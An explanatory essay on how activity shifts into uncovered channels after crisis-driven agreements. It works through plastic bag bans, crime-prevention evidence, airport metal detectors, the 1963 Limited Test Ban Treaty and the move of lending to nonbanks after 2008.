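# How activity moves into the gaps left by agreements made after a crisis

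## What displacement is and how to measure it

A rule against a harmful activity usually restricts one form of it, so people can often continue it in another form. For example, Taylor's *Bag leakage* found that California's bans on plastic carryout bags eliminated about 40 million pounds of those bags, while purchases of plastic trash bags rose by about 12 million pounds. People had been reusing between 12 and 22 percent of the carryout bags as bin liners, and they bought liners when the free bags were no longer available.

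Agreements that governments make after a crisis can have the same problem on a far larger scale. After a disaster or a scare, people demand action, governments restrict the form of the hazard that everyone has just seen, and the activity continues in a form that the agreement doesn't cover. This has happened with nuclear tests, bank lending, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. The problem also arises with limits on artificial intelligence (AI), which may apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, to certain types of model, or to certain companies and countries.

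### Displacement, drift and concealment

*Displacement* is activity that continues in another form, place or organisation because a rule restricted the original one. The restricted form is the *covered channel*, and a form of the same activity that the rule leaves unrestricted is an *uncovered channel*. California's rule restricted carryout bags, the covered channel, but left trash bags as an uncovered one. Climate economists call displacement *leakage*, and terrorism researchers call it *transference* or *substitution*.

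A shift counts as displacement only if the rule caused it. Sales of trash bags might have grown anyway, with the population or with the amount that people throw out. A shift that would have happened without the rule is *drift*, and on a sales chart it looks just like displacement. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that under a carbon price, industrial production can move for many reasons unrelated to the policy, such as growing demand in another region. Lending by firms other than banks grew after the 2008 financial crisis, but that growth may also have been drift.

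Sometimes the details help to distinguish displacement from general growth. Taylor found that sales of small trash bags rose by 120 percent and of medium ones by 64 percent, but of tall ones by only 6 percent. The University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales* describes a second study of California, which put the rise at 55 to 75 percent for 4-gallon bags and 87 to 110 percent for 8-gallon bags, with hardly any change for the 13-gallon bags that fit a kitchen bin. The estimates differ, but in both studies the jump came in the bags closest in size to a grocery bag. General growth in household rubbish would have raised sales of the big bags as well.

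Displacement also differs from *concealment*, the secret continuation of what a rule forbids, as when a shop keeps forbidden bags under the counter. Inspectors and fines can work against concealment because it breaches the rule. They can do nothing about a shopper who buys bin liners, which the rule allows, unless the rule is widened to cover them.

### Why haste leaves gaps

An agreement that governments write quickly is likely to have gaps. People are alarmed by what they saw, and the measures that follow tend to address only that. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime-prevention programmes, American airports installed metal detectors in the early 1970s after a run of hijackings. A metal detector at a boarding gate protects aircraft and very little else. Negotiators in a hurry also settle for what they can verify immediately, as the United States,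 Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1963 when they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Each government or company offers to give up what it will miss least, which is likely to be a form of the activity for which it already has a replacement. The concessions that are easiest to win may therefore remove the least harm. Working out what else could do the same job is slow technical work, and the people who know best are often the ones the rule is meant to restrain.

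This is an argument about how hurried bargaining tends to go, and only the negotiating record of a particular agreement can confirm it. A rival explanation is that negotiators saw many of the gaps and accepted them because they could not have reached an agreement otherwise. A *known gap* is an uncovered channel that the negotiators were aware of when they agreed.

Another bag ban shows how hard it can be to choose between the two explanations. Chicago's 2015 ordinance banned single-use plastic bags less than 2.25 mils thick (a mil is a thousandth of an inch) and left every other disposable bag alone, according to the Cato Institute. Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022) found that bans of this kind led shops to hand out thicker plastic bags for free. Chicago's drafters almost certainly knew that thicker bags existed, since they set a thickness limit, but we can't tell from the ordinance's text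 whether they foresaw that shops would give those bags away.

More time and a few people with technical knowledge would have closed the gap if it came from ignorance. If the parties would not have agreed without the gap, more time would have produced the same text or no text, and the better hope is to widen the rule later. Chicago did roughly that in 2017, when it replaced its ban with a seven-cent tax on all disposable bags, paper and plastic, of any thickness. Homonoff and colleagues found that the tax greatly reduced bag use and overall environmental harm.

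A known gap also changes what a partial agreement should be compared with. If a rule that covers everything was never on offer, the fair comparison is with no agreement, not with that ideal, against which a partial agreement always looks poor. The partial agreement is then worth having unless the activity that moves does more harm than the activity that stops.

### The share of harm removed

Whether it does is a matter of arithmetic. Let L be the *displacement rate*: the rise in uncovered activity that the rule caused, divided by the fall in covered activity. Let r be the harm that one unit of activity does in the uncovered channel relative to the harm that it did in the covered one. If a rule stops C units that each did harm h, then L × C units reappear, and each of them does harm r × h. Subtracting the new harm from the old and dividing by the old gives

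share of harm removed = 1 − L × r

Suppose that 100 units stop and 60 reappear elsewhere, so that L is 0.6. If each displaced unit does half the harm of an original one, the share removed is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, and 70 percent of the harm is gone. If each does double the harm, the result is 1 − 0.6 × 2, which is −0.2: harm has risen by 20 percent, even though 40 units of activity have disappeared for good. The tipping point comes where L × r equals 1. With a substitute three times as harmful as the original, a rule does more harm than good as soon as more than a third of the activity moves. (The percentages refer to the harm that the stopped units used to do. Activity that never stopped in the first place is outside the sum.)

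For the California bags, L is 12 divided by 40, or 0.3. If the harm is the weight of plastic that people use, r is 1 and the bans removed 70 percent. If the harm is litter, r is presumably much lower, because a bin liner tends to reach the dump with the rubbish inside it. Because r depends on which harm we consider, people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a rule worked.

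The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage, like L, as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act divided by the reduction inside them. Here r is 1, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. The panel describes two routes. Production may relocate to places with weaker rules, or the countries that act may burn less fuel, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. The price route displaces emissions without anyone evading the policy, and the people who burn the extra fuel may never have heard of it.

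L is a ratio of two changes that the rule caused, and nobody can observe either directly. IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, gives the climate panel's 2014 wording, which counts the reduction "relative to a baseline". A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and it can change whether the rule appears to have reduced harm. If 40 of the 60 units that reappeared would have come anyway, L is 0.2 instead of 0.6. With a substitute twice as harmful as the original, the rule has then removed 60 percent of the harm, where it seemed to have added 20 percent. If the rule did cause all 60 units to appear, but half of the 100 units that stopped would have stopped without it, the rule caused a fall of only 50, and L rises to 1.2.

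Taylor could estimate a baseline because California's bans were local and their variation from place to place was close to random. She had scanner data on sales at 546 retailers, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Criminologists also compare places. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which relates the change in crime in a buffer zone around a target area to the change inside the target area. If crime did not fall in the target area, a rise in the buffer zone is not evidence of displacement, because there was nothing to displace. International agreements rarely allow such comparisons because they take effect on one date, often for every country that matters, so the baseline has to come from earlier trends or informed guesswork.

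### Evidence from crime prevention

Criminologists, who have tested for displacement more than anyone, have mostly found that blocking one route does not simply send everyone down the next, although many people assume it does. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime, such as improving a shop's security, rather than changing the people who commit it. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, they began with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 allowed some check for displacement. Those 102 contained about 570 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of these checks, and the opposite, a spill-over benefit where crime also fell outside the reach of the measure, appeared in 27 percent.

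The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also breaks the results down by what the offenders might have changed:

| Type | What changes | Number of checks | Displacement | Spill-over benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | the place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | the kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | the victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | the method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
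| Temporal | the time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and spill-over benefits are evenly balanced in the bottom row almost entirely because of the top row, checks on place. These make up nearly half of the total, and benefits clearly outnumber displacement in them. In the remaining 300 checks, displacement appears in 28 percent and spill-over benefits in 17 percent. This is less reassuring for treaties, because activity that escapes an agreement typically changes its form, and the closest equivalents in the table are a new method or a new kind of crime.

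The 26 percent figure counts how often displacement appeared, not how much occurred, so it isn't a displacement rate either. A better guide to L comes from 13 studies that let Guerette and Bowers compare spatial displacement with the gain in the target area. When displacement occurred in those studies, it tended to be smaller than the gain, which puts L below 1. The underlying data are still rough, because the reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, many of the studies had designs too weak to support a confident conclusion, and some displacement can't be observed, as when a thief moves to another jurisdiction or takes up internet fraud.

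According to the Center, thwarted thieves often give up because the substitute is not worth the trouble. A casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Offenders stay close to the places and methods they know. They also often overestimate how far a new measure reaches, which explains the spill-over benefits. Where these benefits exceed the displaced harm, L is negative, and the rule removes more harm than the stopped units alone used to cause.

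According to the same account, the offenders who do move are career criminals, addicts, and those who commit crimes for money. A government with a weapons programme or a lender with shareholders resembles the career criminal more than the casual shoplifter. Moving into channels that an agreement doesn't cover is also lawful, whereas a burglar who switches to stealing cars is still committing a crime. Both points suggest that displacement will be more frequent after international agreements than in the crime studies, though how much more is unknown.

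### Evidence from airport metal detectors

The evidence looks quite different for terrorists, who are among the most determined offenders. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 and estimated the effects of six policies, including airport metal detectors. They mainly used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each type of attack from the recent past of all the types, so it can detect kidnappings rising as hijackings fall. They also used intervention analysis, which estimates how far each series shifted when a policy began. The baseline is the model's projection without that shift.

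The detectors reduced hijackings and, as a spill-over benefit, incidents involving diplomats. But kidnappings, barricade missions (in which attackers hold hostages inside a building) and assassinations went up. In the long run, fortifying American embassies similarly reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. "Covered" has a looser sense here than in a treaty, since kidnapping was already a crime and the detectors only made hijacking harder.

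In *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a profile of Enders from Enders's university, Bocchino reports that Enders found a one-for-one substitution, in which the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. CrimeSolutions summarises a pooled analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) with a similar result. Across five studies, tighter airport security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, and the net change was not statistically significant. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an L of roughly 1.1. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely cover the same attacks, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

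Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) note in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that the terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did. This suggests that r was above 1, and with L near 1, any r above 1 means that harm went up. Sandler has drawn a similar conclusion about attacks on people instead of buildings. He told the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, that there may have been fewer recorded incidents but that the human toll was greater. On casualties alone, the detectors may have made matters worse. The estimates are too loose to be sure, and casualties leave out whatever else people feared from hijackings.

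Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, used a different database and looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were installed, since only those groups had attacks to displace. They found a mixture of displacement and spill-over benefits across methods, targets and weapons. The one-for-one result is therefore probably too simple, even for this case.

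The covered channel doesn't stay shut either. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe hijackers who got past metal detectors between 1978 and 1981, first with plastic guns and later with bottles of liquid that they said was flammable and threatened to ignite. A value of L measured in the first three years of a rule may therefore be wrong by the tenth, and so may the estimate of how much the rule stopped.

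Three questions therefore need answering about any agreement made after a crisis. The first is whether the negotiators knew about the gap when they agreed, which determines whether better drafting could have helped. The evidence is in drafts, minutes and memoirs. The second is how much activity moved because of the rule, excluding drift and concealment. This quantity is L, and an estimate of it is only as good as its baseline. The third is whether total harm fell. A fall in the covered channel, such as the fall in hijackings, does not show that total harm fell.

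## Nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground, as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country that sets them off. The three governments stopped testing in the open air but continued underground until the early 1990s.

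The danger visible to the public was fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion throws into the air and that settles on land and sea. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with a force of about 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), almost double the prediction. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts that the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and the inhabitants of a nearby atoll got radiation sickness. Campaigns against testing grew in many countries. In 2001, American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

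### From a full ban to a partial one

The negotiators set out to ban every test. Burr and Montford trace the talks through declassified American documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then suspended their tests and opened talks on 31 October 1958.

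Underground tests were the obstacle. A small one shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union at first demanded a veto over such visits, and later the two sides argued over how many to allow each year. Washington's standard figure of 20 came down to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, usually spoke of three. He withdrew the offer in late 1961, returned to two or three at the end of 1962 and would go no higher. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

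Part of the American demand for inspections rested on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that far more Soviet earthquakes than expected would look like explosions, so more inspections would be needed. The Soviet delegates called the new data a diversion. They were right to doubt the numbers, because the analysts had badly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

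The talks were close to success in the spring of 1960 when a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed within weeks. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both keener on an agreement, but they still disagreed on the number of inspections. Khrushchev dismissed a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, then proposed one himself on 2 July. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators agreed on a text ten days later.

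### A gap that the Joint Chiefs wanted

The idea of exempting underground tests was more than four years old when the treaty was negotiated in ten days in 1963, so haste doesn't explain the gap. In January 1959 John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested banning atmospheric tests but not underground ones. Three months later the United States and Britain formally offered a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes as a proposed first step towards a comprehensive treaty. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, backed the offer even though he had warned that spring that any permitted testing could give a loophole to countries that wanted the bomb. Some of Kennedy's advisers saw the same weakness in 1963 but, according to Burr and Montford, "believed it was worth a try".

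The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) saw benefits in leaving underground tests out of the ban. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, they told the Secretary of Defense that a partial ban would be militarily disadvantageous but less objectionable than a full one. The United States had more experience of underground testing and would start with an advantage. Continued tests would also keep the weapons laboratories busy and their scientists in their jobs, and a partial ban needed no inspectors on Soviet soil.

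In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the test ban treaty, on conditions. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* lists four "safeguards", the first of which is a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground test programme. The others are well-staffed weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty would have failed in the Senate if the Chiefs had opposed it. With their support, it passed by 80 votes to 19.

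Underground testing was a known gap, and continuing it was part of what it took to get the treaty ratified. Better drafting in Moscow would not have closed the gap. The earthquake error is the only evidence against this view, since correct figures would have weakened the case for so many inspections. But Khrushchev disliked having any inspectors, and in June 1963 the Joint Chiefs had advised against any full ban that did not allow tests too small for monitors to detect.

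### How many tests moved underground

The table adds up the yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). Other tallies differ slightly. For instance, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists a total of 528 atmospheric tests, compared with 530 here.

| Country | Atmospheric, 1945–63 | Underground, 1945–63 | Atmospheric, 1964–96 | Underground, 1964–96 |
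|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 461 | 141 | 69 | 1,377 |

The three signatories went from 457 atmospheric tests before the treaty to none after it, and from 136 underground tests to 1,199. The rise is more than twice the fall, but this ratio is not a reliable displacement rate. The two periods differ in length, and the years just before the treaty were unusual. The signatories carried out no tests in 1959 and 1960, then set off 175 bombs in the atmosphere in 1961 and 1962, more than a third of all their atmospheric tests.

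In the ten years after the treaty, 1964 to 1973, they averaged 56.6 underground tests a year. The displacement rate, L, depends almost entirely on which earlier years we compare that with:

| Earlier years taken as the baseline | Atmospheric tests per year | Underground tests per year | Resulting L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58, before the moratorium | 33.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1954–63, pause and surge included | 40.2 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
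| 1961–62, the surge alone | 87.5 | 35.5 | 0.2 |

The bottom row makes the treaty appear to have greatly reduced testing of every kind. That result depends on both sides keeping up the pace of 1962 for a decade without the treaty, which is hard to believe, because their laboratories were then trying out a backlog of designs from a pause of almost three years. The top row leaves out the surge but depends on underground testing staying rare without the treaty, and it was already spreading. The middle row is the least flawed because it covers a full cycle of testing, pause and catching up. On that basis, the signatories conducted about 54 tests a year of all kinds before the treaty and 57 after it, so L was probably around 1.

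Much of the American move to underground testing may have been under way before the treaty. The United States made 57 underground tests in 1962, a number it never exceeded in any year under the treaty. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, Kennedy responded with underground tests and did not return to atmospheric testing until the following spring. He was clearly willing to test underground before any rule required it. The treaty's effect on Soviet testing is much clearer. The Soviet Union had made two underground tests before the treaty, made nine in 1964, and reached 24 a year by 1972. Without a ban it would presumably have continued atmospheric testing over its Arctic test site.

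### Less fallout, almost as much weapons development

The share of harm that the treaty removed is 1 − L × r, where r is the harm that an underground test does relative to an atmospheric one. For fallout, r is tiny because a well-buried explosion keeps nearly all of its radioactivity in the rock. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (UNSCEAR, 2000), from the UN's scientific committee on radiation, notes that underground tests release radioactive material only infrequently. If we suppose, for illustration, that an average underground test did one percent as much fallout damage as an atmospheric one, the treaty removed about 99 percent of the harm with L at 1.1 and 98 percent with L at 1.6.

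UNSCEAR counts 543 atmospheric tests by all countries, with a total yield of 440 megatons. The heaviest years were, in descending order, 1962, 1961, 1958 and 1954. It estimates that the worldwide average dose from those tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, as debris from the 1961 and 1962 tests came down, and had fallen below 0.006 millisieverts by the 1990s. People downwind of the test sites had received far more. On Rongelap atoll, the 1954 explosion at Bikini gave an average external dose of 1.9 sieverts, about 17,000 times the 1963 worldwide average.

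The treaty was not the only reason fallout declined. Nearly two thirds of the 440 megatons came from 25 very large explosions, and the Soviet Union was not going to test a 50-megaton bomb every year, so fallout would have dropped from its peak without a treaty. But the treaty made it much harder to resume atmospheric testing. The 1958 moratorium was not a treaty, and after the Soviet Union abandoned it, the atmosphere had its two worst years in a row.

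For weapons development the same formula gives nearly the opposite result, because a bomb designer can learn most of what matters from a buried explosion. But according to the Joint Chiefs' July memorandum, without atmospheric tests the United States couldn't explore weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, check how its missile silos would withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nearby explosion, try out a complete missile defence system, or train troops with live tactical weapons. Because of these losses, r was below 1. If r was 0.8 (a guess) and L was 1.1, the treaty removed about 12 percent of the weapons development that the stopped tests would have supported.

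With L at 0.2, the surge baseline would turn that 12 percent into more than 80, but other evidence is against such a large effect. In their August statement the Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to be able to use underground tests to catch up in small tactical weapons, where the United States probably led. They also thought that both sides could still build missile defences, though not such good ones. The treaty did put very large bombs out of reach, but the Chiefs had never regarded them as important. According to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*, the world's arsenals grew from about 37,000 weapons in 1965 to 47,000 in 1975 and over 60,000 in the late 1980s. Those totals reflect production more than testing, but they don't suggest that weapons makers lacked usable designs.

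Cost was perhaps the main limit on testing, because underground tests were more expensive. The Chiefs noted with some satisfaction that catching up would strain Soviet resources.

### Leaks across borders

Underground tests sometimes vented gas and dust through cracks in the ground. If radioactive debris then crossed a border, the test breached the treaty and was not a case of displacement. Some American negotiators had foreseen the problem, but nobody settled what "radioactive debris" meant before the signing. Moscow took the term to cover only particles, while Washington included gases.

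According to the National Security Archive (2013), a group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, American monitors in the Far East collected debris from a Soviet underground test in January 1965. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, who six days later denied in effect that anything had crossed the border. A Soviet explosion of about 1.2 megatons in October 1966 also leaked, and the ambassador then asked Washington to stop raising such incidents, saying that others could exploit them to undermine the treaty.

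The worst American leak came from Baneberry, an underground test in Nevada on 18 December 1970. It sent a radioactive cloud up to 8,000 feet. Radiation reached a camp housing hundreds of workers, and Canada detected radioactive particles on its side of the border. The United States halted underground tests for six months and put much more effort into containment. When the Soviet ambassador complained, an American official handed him a note about Soviet leaks in the same month.

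By then the two governments were in the habit of complaining only in private. In December 1971 an American diplomat told a British colleague that the "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" suited both sides, although there may never have been an explicit agreement. He counted six Soviet leaks in the previous year. Washington continued to protest secretly into the mid-1980s and acknowledged these protests only in May 1986, at the time of the Chernobyl accident. It wanted the Soviet Union to contain its tests better, partly because publicity about leaks would feed opposition to all nuclear testing. Neither government wanted to enforce this clause in public, because doing so would most likely have harmed its own test programme.

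Leaks from underground tests added little to total fallout. State Department analysts complained in 1974 that Soviet venting happened "regularly year after year", but monitors can detect quantities far too small to raise the average dose, which by 1979 was almost ten times lower than in 1963. Underground tests could still contaminate the surrounding area. UNSCEAR mentions plutonium from a Nevada test that was found 30 years later in a monitoring well 1.3 kilometres away, in dry ground where nobody had expected it to move.

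### France and China

France and China never signed the test ban. France conducted 46 atmospheric tests after 1963, the last in 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere 23 times, the last in 1980. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts the atmospheric yield at 10 megatons for France and 21.9 megatons for China, which together is about 7 percent of the world total.

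France and China already had their own nuclear programmes and would have tested with or without the treaty, so their tests weren't a case of displacement. American monitoring of the French tests was closer to one, because it gathered data that the United States could no longer collect from its own explosions. In 1972 the State Department objected that the monitoring operation, code-named NICE DOG, came close to taking part in an atmospheric test, which the treaty also forbids. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled the department. The following year the Pentagon won approval to send radar signals from helicopters through a French mushroom cloud as a missile defence experiment.

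Both holdouts, France and China, eventually moved their tests underground, and other governments helped push them to do so. France faced protests from Australia, New Zealand and Latin American countries on the Pacific, opposition from Greenpeace, and a ruling against it by the International Court of Justice. In 1975 President Ford approved technical help for French underground tests so that France would not return to atmospheric ones. A Chinese official told American diplomats in 1980 that China needed atmospheric tests until it could test underground, and could stop them sooner if the United States gave the help Beijing had requested. The gap the treaty left for underground tests was useful here, because it gave states that refused to stop testing an acceptable way to stop spreading fallout.

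### Did the partial ban delay a full one?

Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but also a failure, because it helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine. A stronger version of this criticism is that the public had campaigned more against fallout than against bombs, so the pressure for a full ban ended when the fallout did. The opposing view, which the United States and Britain offered in 1959, is that a partial ban is a first step.

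Events after 1963 support much of the complaint. The National Security Archive finds no serious attempt to revive the full ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. The safeguards also gave the underground programme lasting supporters. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs valued the tests for keeping scientists in the laboratories. Ten years later John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, argued against a full ban partly because those scientists might lose interest if they could no longer test.

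The next limit was loose. In early 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a complete ban, which President Nixon and Kissinger rejected. The two countries instead agreed on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. American weapons officials had asked for as much as 200, Nixon had mentioned 100 in the talks, and Kissinger pushed for 150 to leave a margin for explosions larger than planned. The limit ruled out the huge Soviet tests behind some of the worst leaks. But the treaty did not limit the number of tests, and the Soviet average rose from 17 a year in 1964–73 to 23 in 1976–85. The treaty then stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* dates its entry into force to December 1990. Carter's negotiations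 for a full ban had stalled long before then, and the Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not resume them.

A third of the parties to the 1963 treaty could demand a conference to amend it, and in 1988 a group of non-nuclear states, among them Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending it to all environments. But any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties. The United States made clear it would block the change, and the conference of January 1991 ended in deadlock. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, came out of separate negotiations, after the Cold War had ended, Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and detection had improved. In the 33 years between the two treaties, the signatories of the first conducted some 1,200 underground tests.

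Yet the complaint holds only if continued public pressure could have brought about a full ban, and there is little sign that it could have. Alarm about fallout was at its height between 1954 and 1963, but before the treaty it led only to a moratorium that lasted less than three years. The officers who insisted on underground tests in 1963 would have opposed a full ban just as strongly in 1965, with the same doubts about inspection. The partial ban probably did weaken the movement for a full one, but it is much less likely to have prevented a full ban in the 1960s.

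The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty had still not taken effect by its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It needs ratification by 44 named states and lacks nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia (which withdrew its ratification in 2023) and the United States. As of August 2024, 187 countries had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to the United Nations. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996, all underground and most recently in 2017.

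In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and that some people took the order to mean missile tests and others nuclear explosions. The State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, then accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, reports that the test-ban organisation had detected no explosion on that date and that American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves.

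The dispute concerns explosions too small to detect reliably, a problem that also troubled the negotiators of 1958. DiNanno put the alleged Chinese tests at "hundreds of tons", and Burr and Montford had described reliable detection only above one kiloton. If the charge is true, China was concealing a violation, since signatories must respect the treaty even before it takes effect. China and Russia both deny secret testing. DiNanno told a Senate committee that the administration had not decided what any test programme would look like, and he declined to rule out underground explosions, according to *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times in March 2026. He said the administration had not discussed atmospheric tests.

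## Bank lending after the 2008 crisis

In the autumn of 2008 several of the world's largest banks failed or survived only with public money. Governments responded by making banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, under an international standard called Basel III. Since then a good deal of lending to companies and home buyers has moved to *nonbanks*, also called *shadow banks*, such as investment funds, finance companies and insurers. These legally provide credit without taking insured deposits.

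Governments wanted to reduce the risk that lenders would fail together in a slump and damage the wider economy. Loans, unlike nuclear tests, are useful, so reducing lending was not itself a goal.

### Why a capital rule makes a bank loan dearer

A bank lends mostly other people's money. When borrowers fail to repay, the loss falls first on the bank's shareholders, whose stake is its *capital*. A bank with $8 of capital behind every $100 of loans can lose $8 before its depositors are at risk. A capital requirement sets a minimum for that stake as a percentage of *risk-weighted* assets, a total that counts an ordinary company loan in full and safer assets at a fraction of their value.

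Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so capital is an expensive way to fund a loan. In this invented example, shareholders and fund investors both want 12 percent a year. The fund pays a little more than the bank to borrow because its lenders are uninsured.

| Lender | Own money at 12% | Borrowed money | Yearly cost of funding a $100 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 8% requirement | $8 | $92 at 3% | $3.72 |
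| Bank, 12% requirement | $12 | $88 at 3% | $4.08 |
| Fund, no requirement | $5 | $95 at 3.4% | $3.83 |

Under the higher capital requirement, the fund replaces the bank as the cheaper lender, although the borrower and the risk are the same. The example probably overstates the change, because shareholders in a bank with more capital run less risk and may accept a lower return. But even a small difference in price can move a large loan from the bank to the fund.

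### The boundary problem

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, gave the general form of this argument during the crisis in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He points out that an effective rule penalises firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside, so business moves outside it. Stricter rules increase the reward for moving. A financial rule that displaces no business may therefore be too weak to have much effect.

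*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that Goodhart co-wrote after the G20 group of large economies met in November 2008, describes how regulated banks lose business to outsiders and also set up outside operations of their own. Before 2007, banks did this with "conduits" and "structured investment vehicles", separate companies that held loans and securities off the banks' books. When borrowers stopped paying, much of the loss came back to the parent banks.

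The boundary between regulated and unregulated lenders can also make a panic worse. In good times, investors move money to unregulated lenders, where returns are higher. When they get scared, they move it to where the government offers protection, and the unregulated lenders have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. A rule that pushes lending outside the regulated banks therefore also increases the amount of money that investors can withdraw in a panic.

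Moving the regulatory boundary doesn't solve the problem. If supervision starts at a certain size, firms cluster just below that size. If the law protects only very safe "narrow" banks, other firms grow faster and end up doing most of the lending, and their customers demand protection too. The report describes both regulating every financial firm alike and regulating none as unworkable. It recommends drawing the line where customers are least likely to cross it, and supervising any firm whose failure would disrupt an important market.

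### What governments agreed by 2010

The main reforms took about two years to agree. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, in July 2010. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, announced Basel III on 12 September 2010 and published the text that December. The standard raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, added a 2.5 percent buffer, and gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. Goodhart wrote in late 2010 that some people already thought reform was losing momentum.

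The G20's leaders endorsed Basel III in Seoul in November 2010. There they also asked the Financial Stability Board, which they had set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators, to recommend ways of regulating shadow banking. So governments knew that nonbank lending was a gap when they adopted the rule. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* had already warned that any new regulation of this kind would bring new boundary problems. It also criticized supervisors who were surprised by the conduits in 2007, saying "they should not have been".

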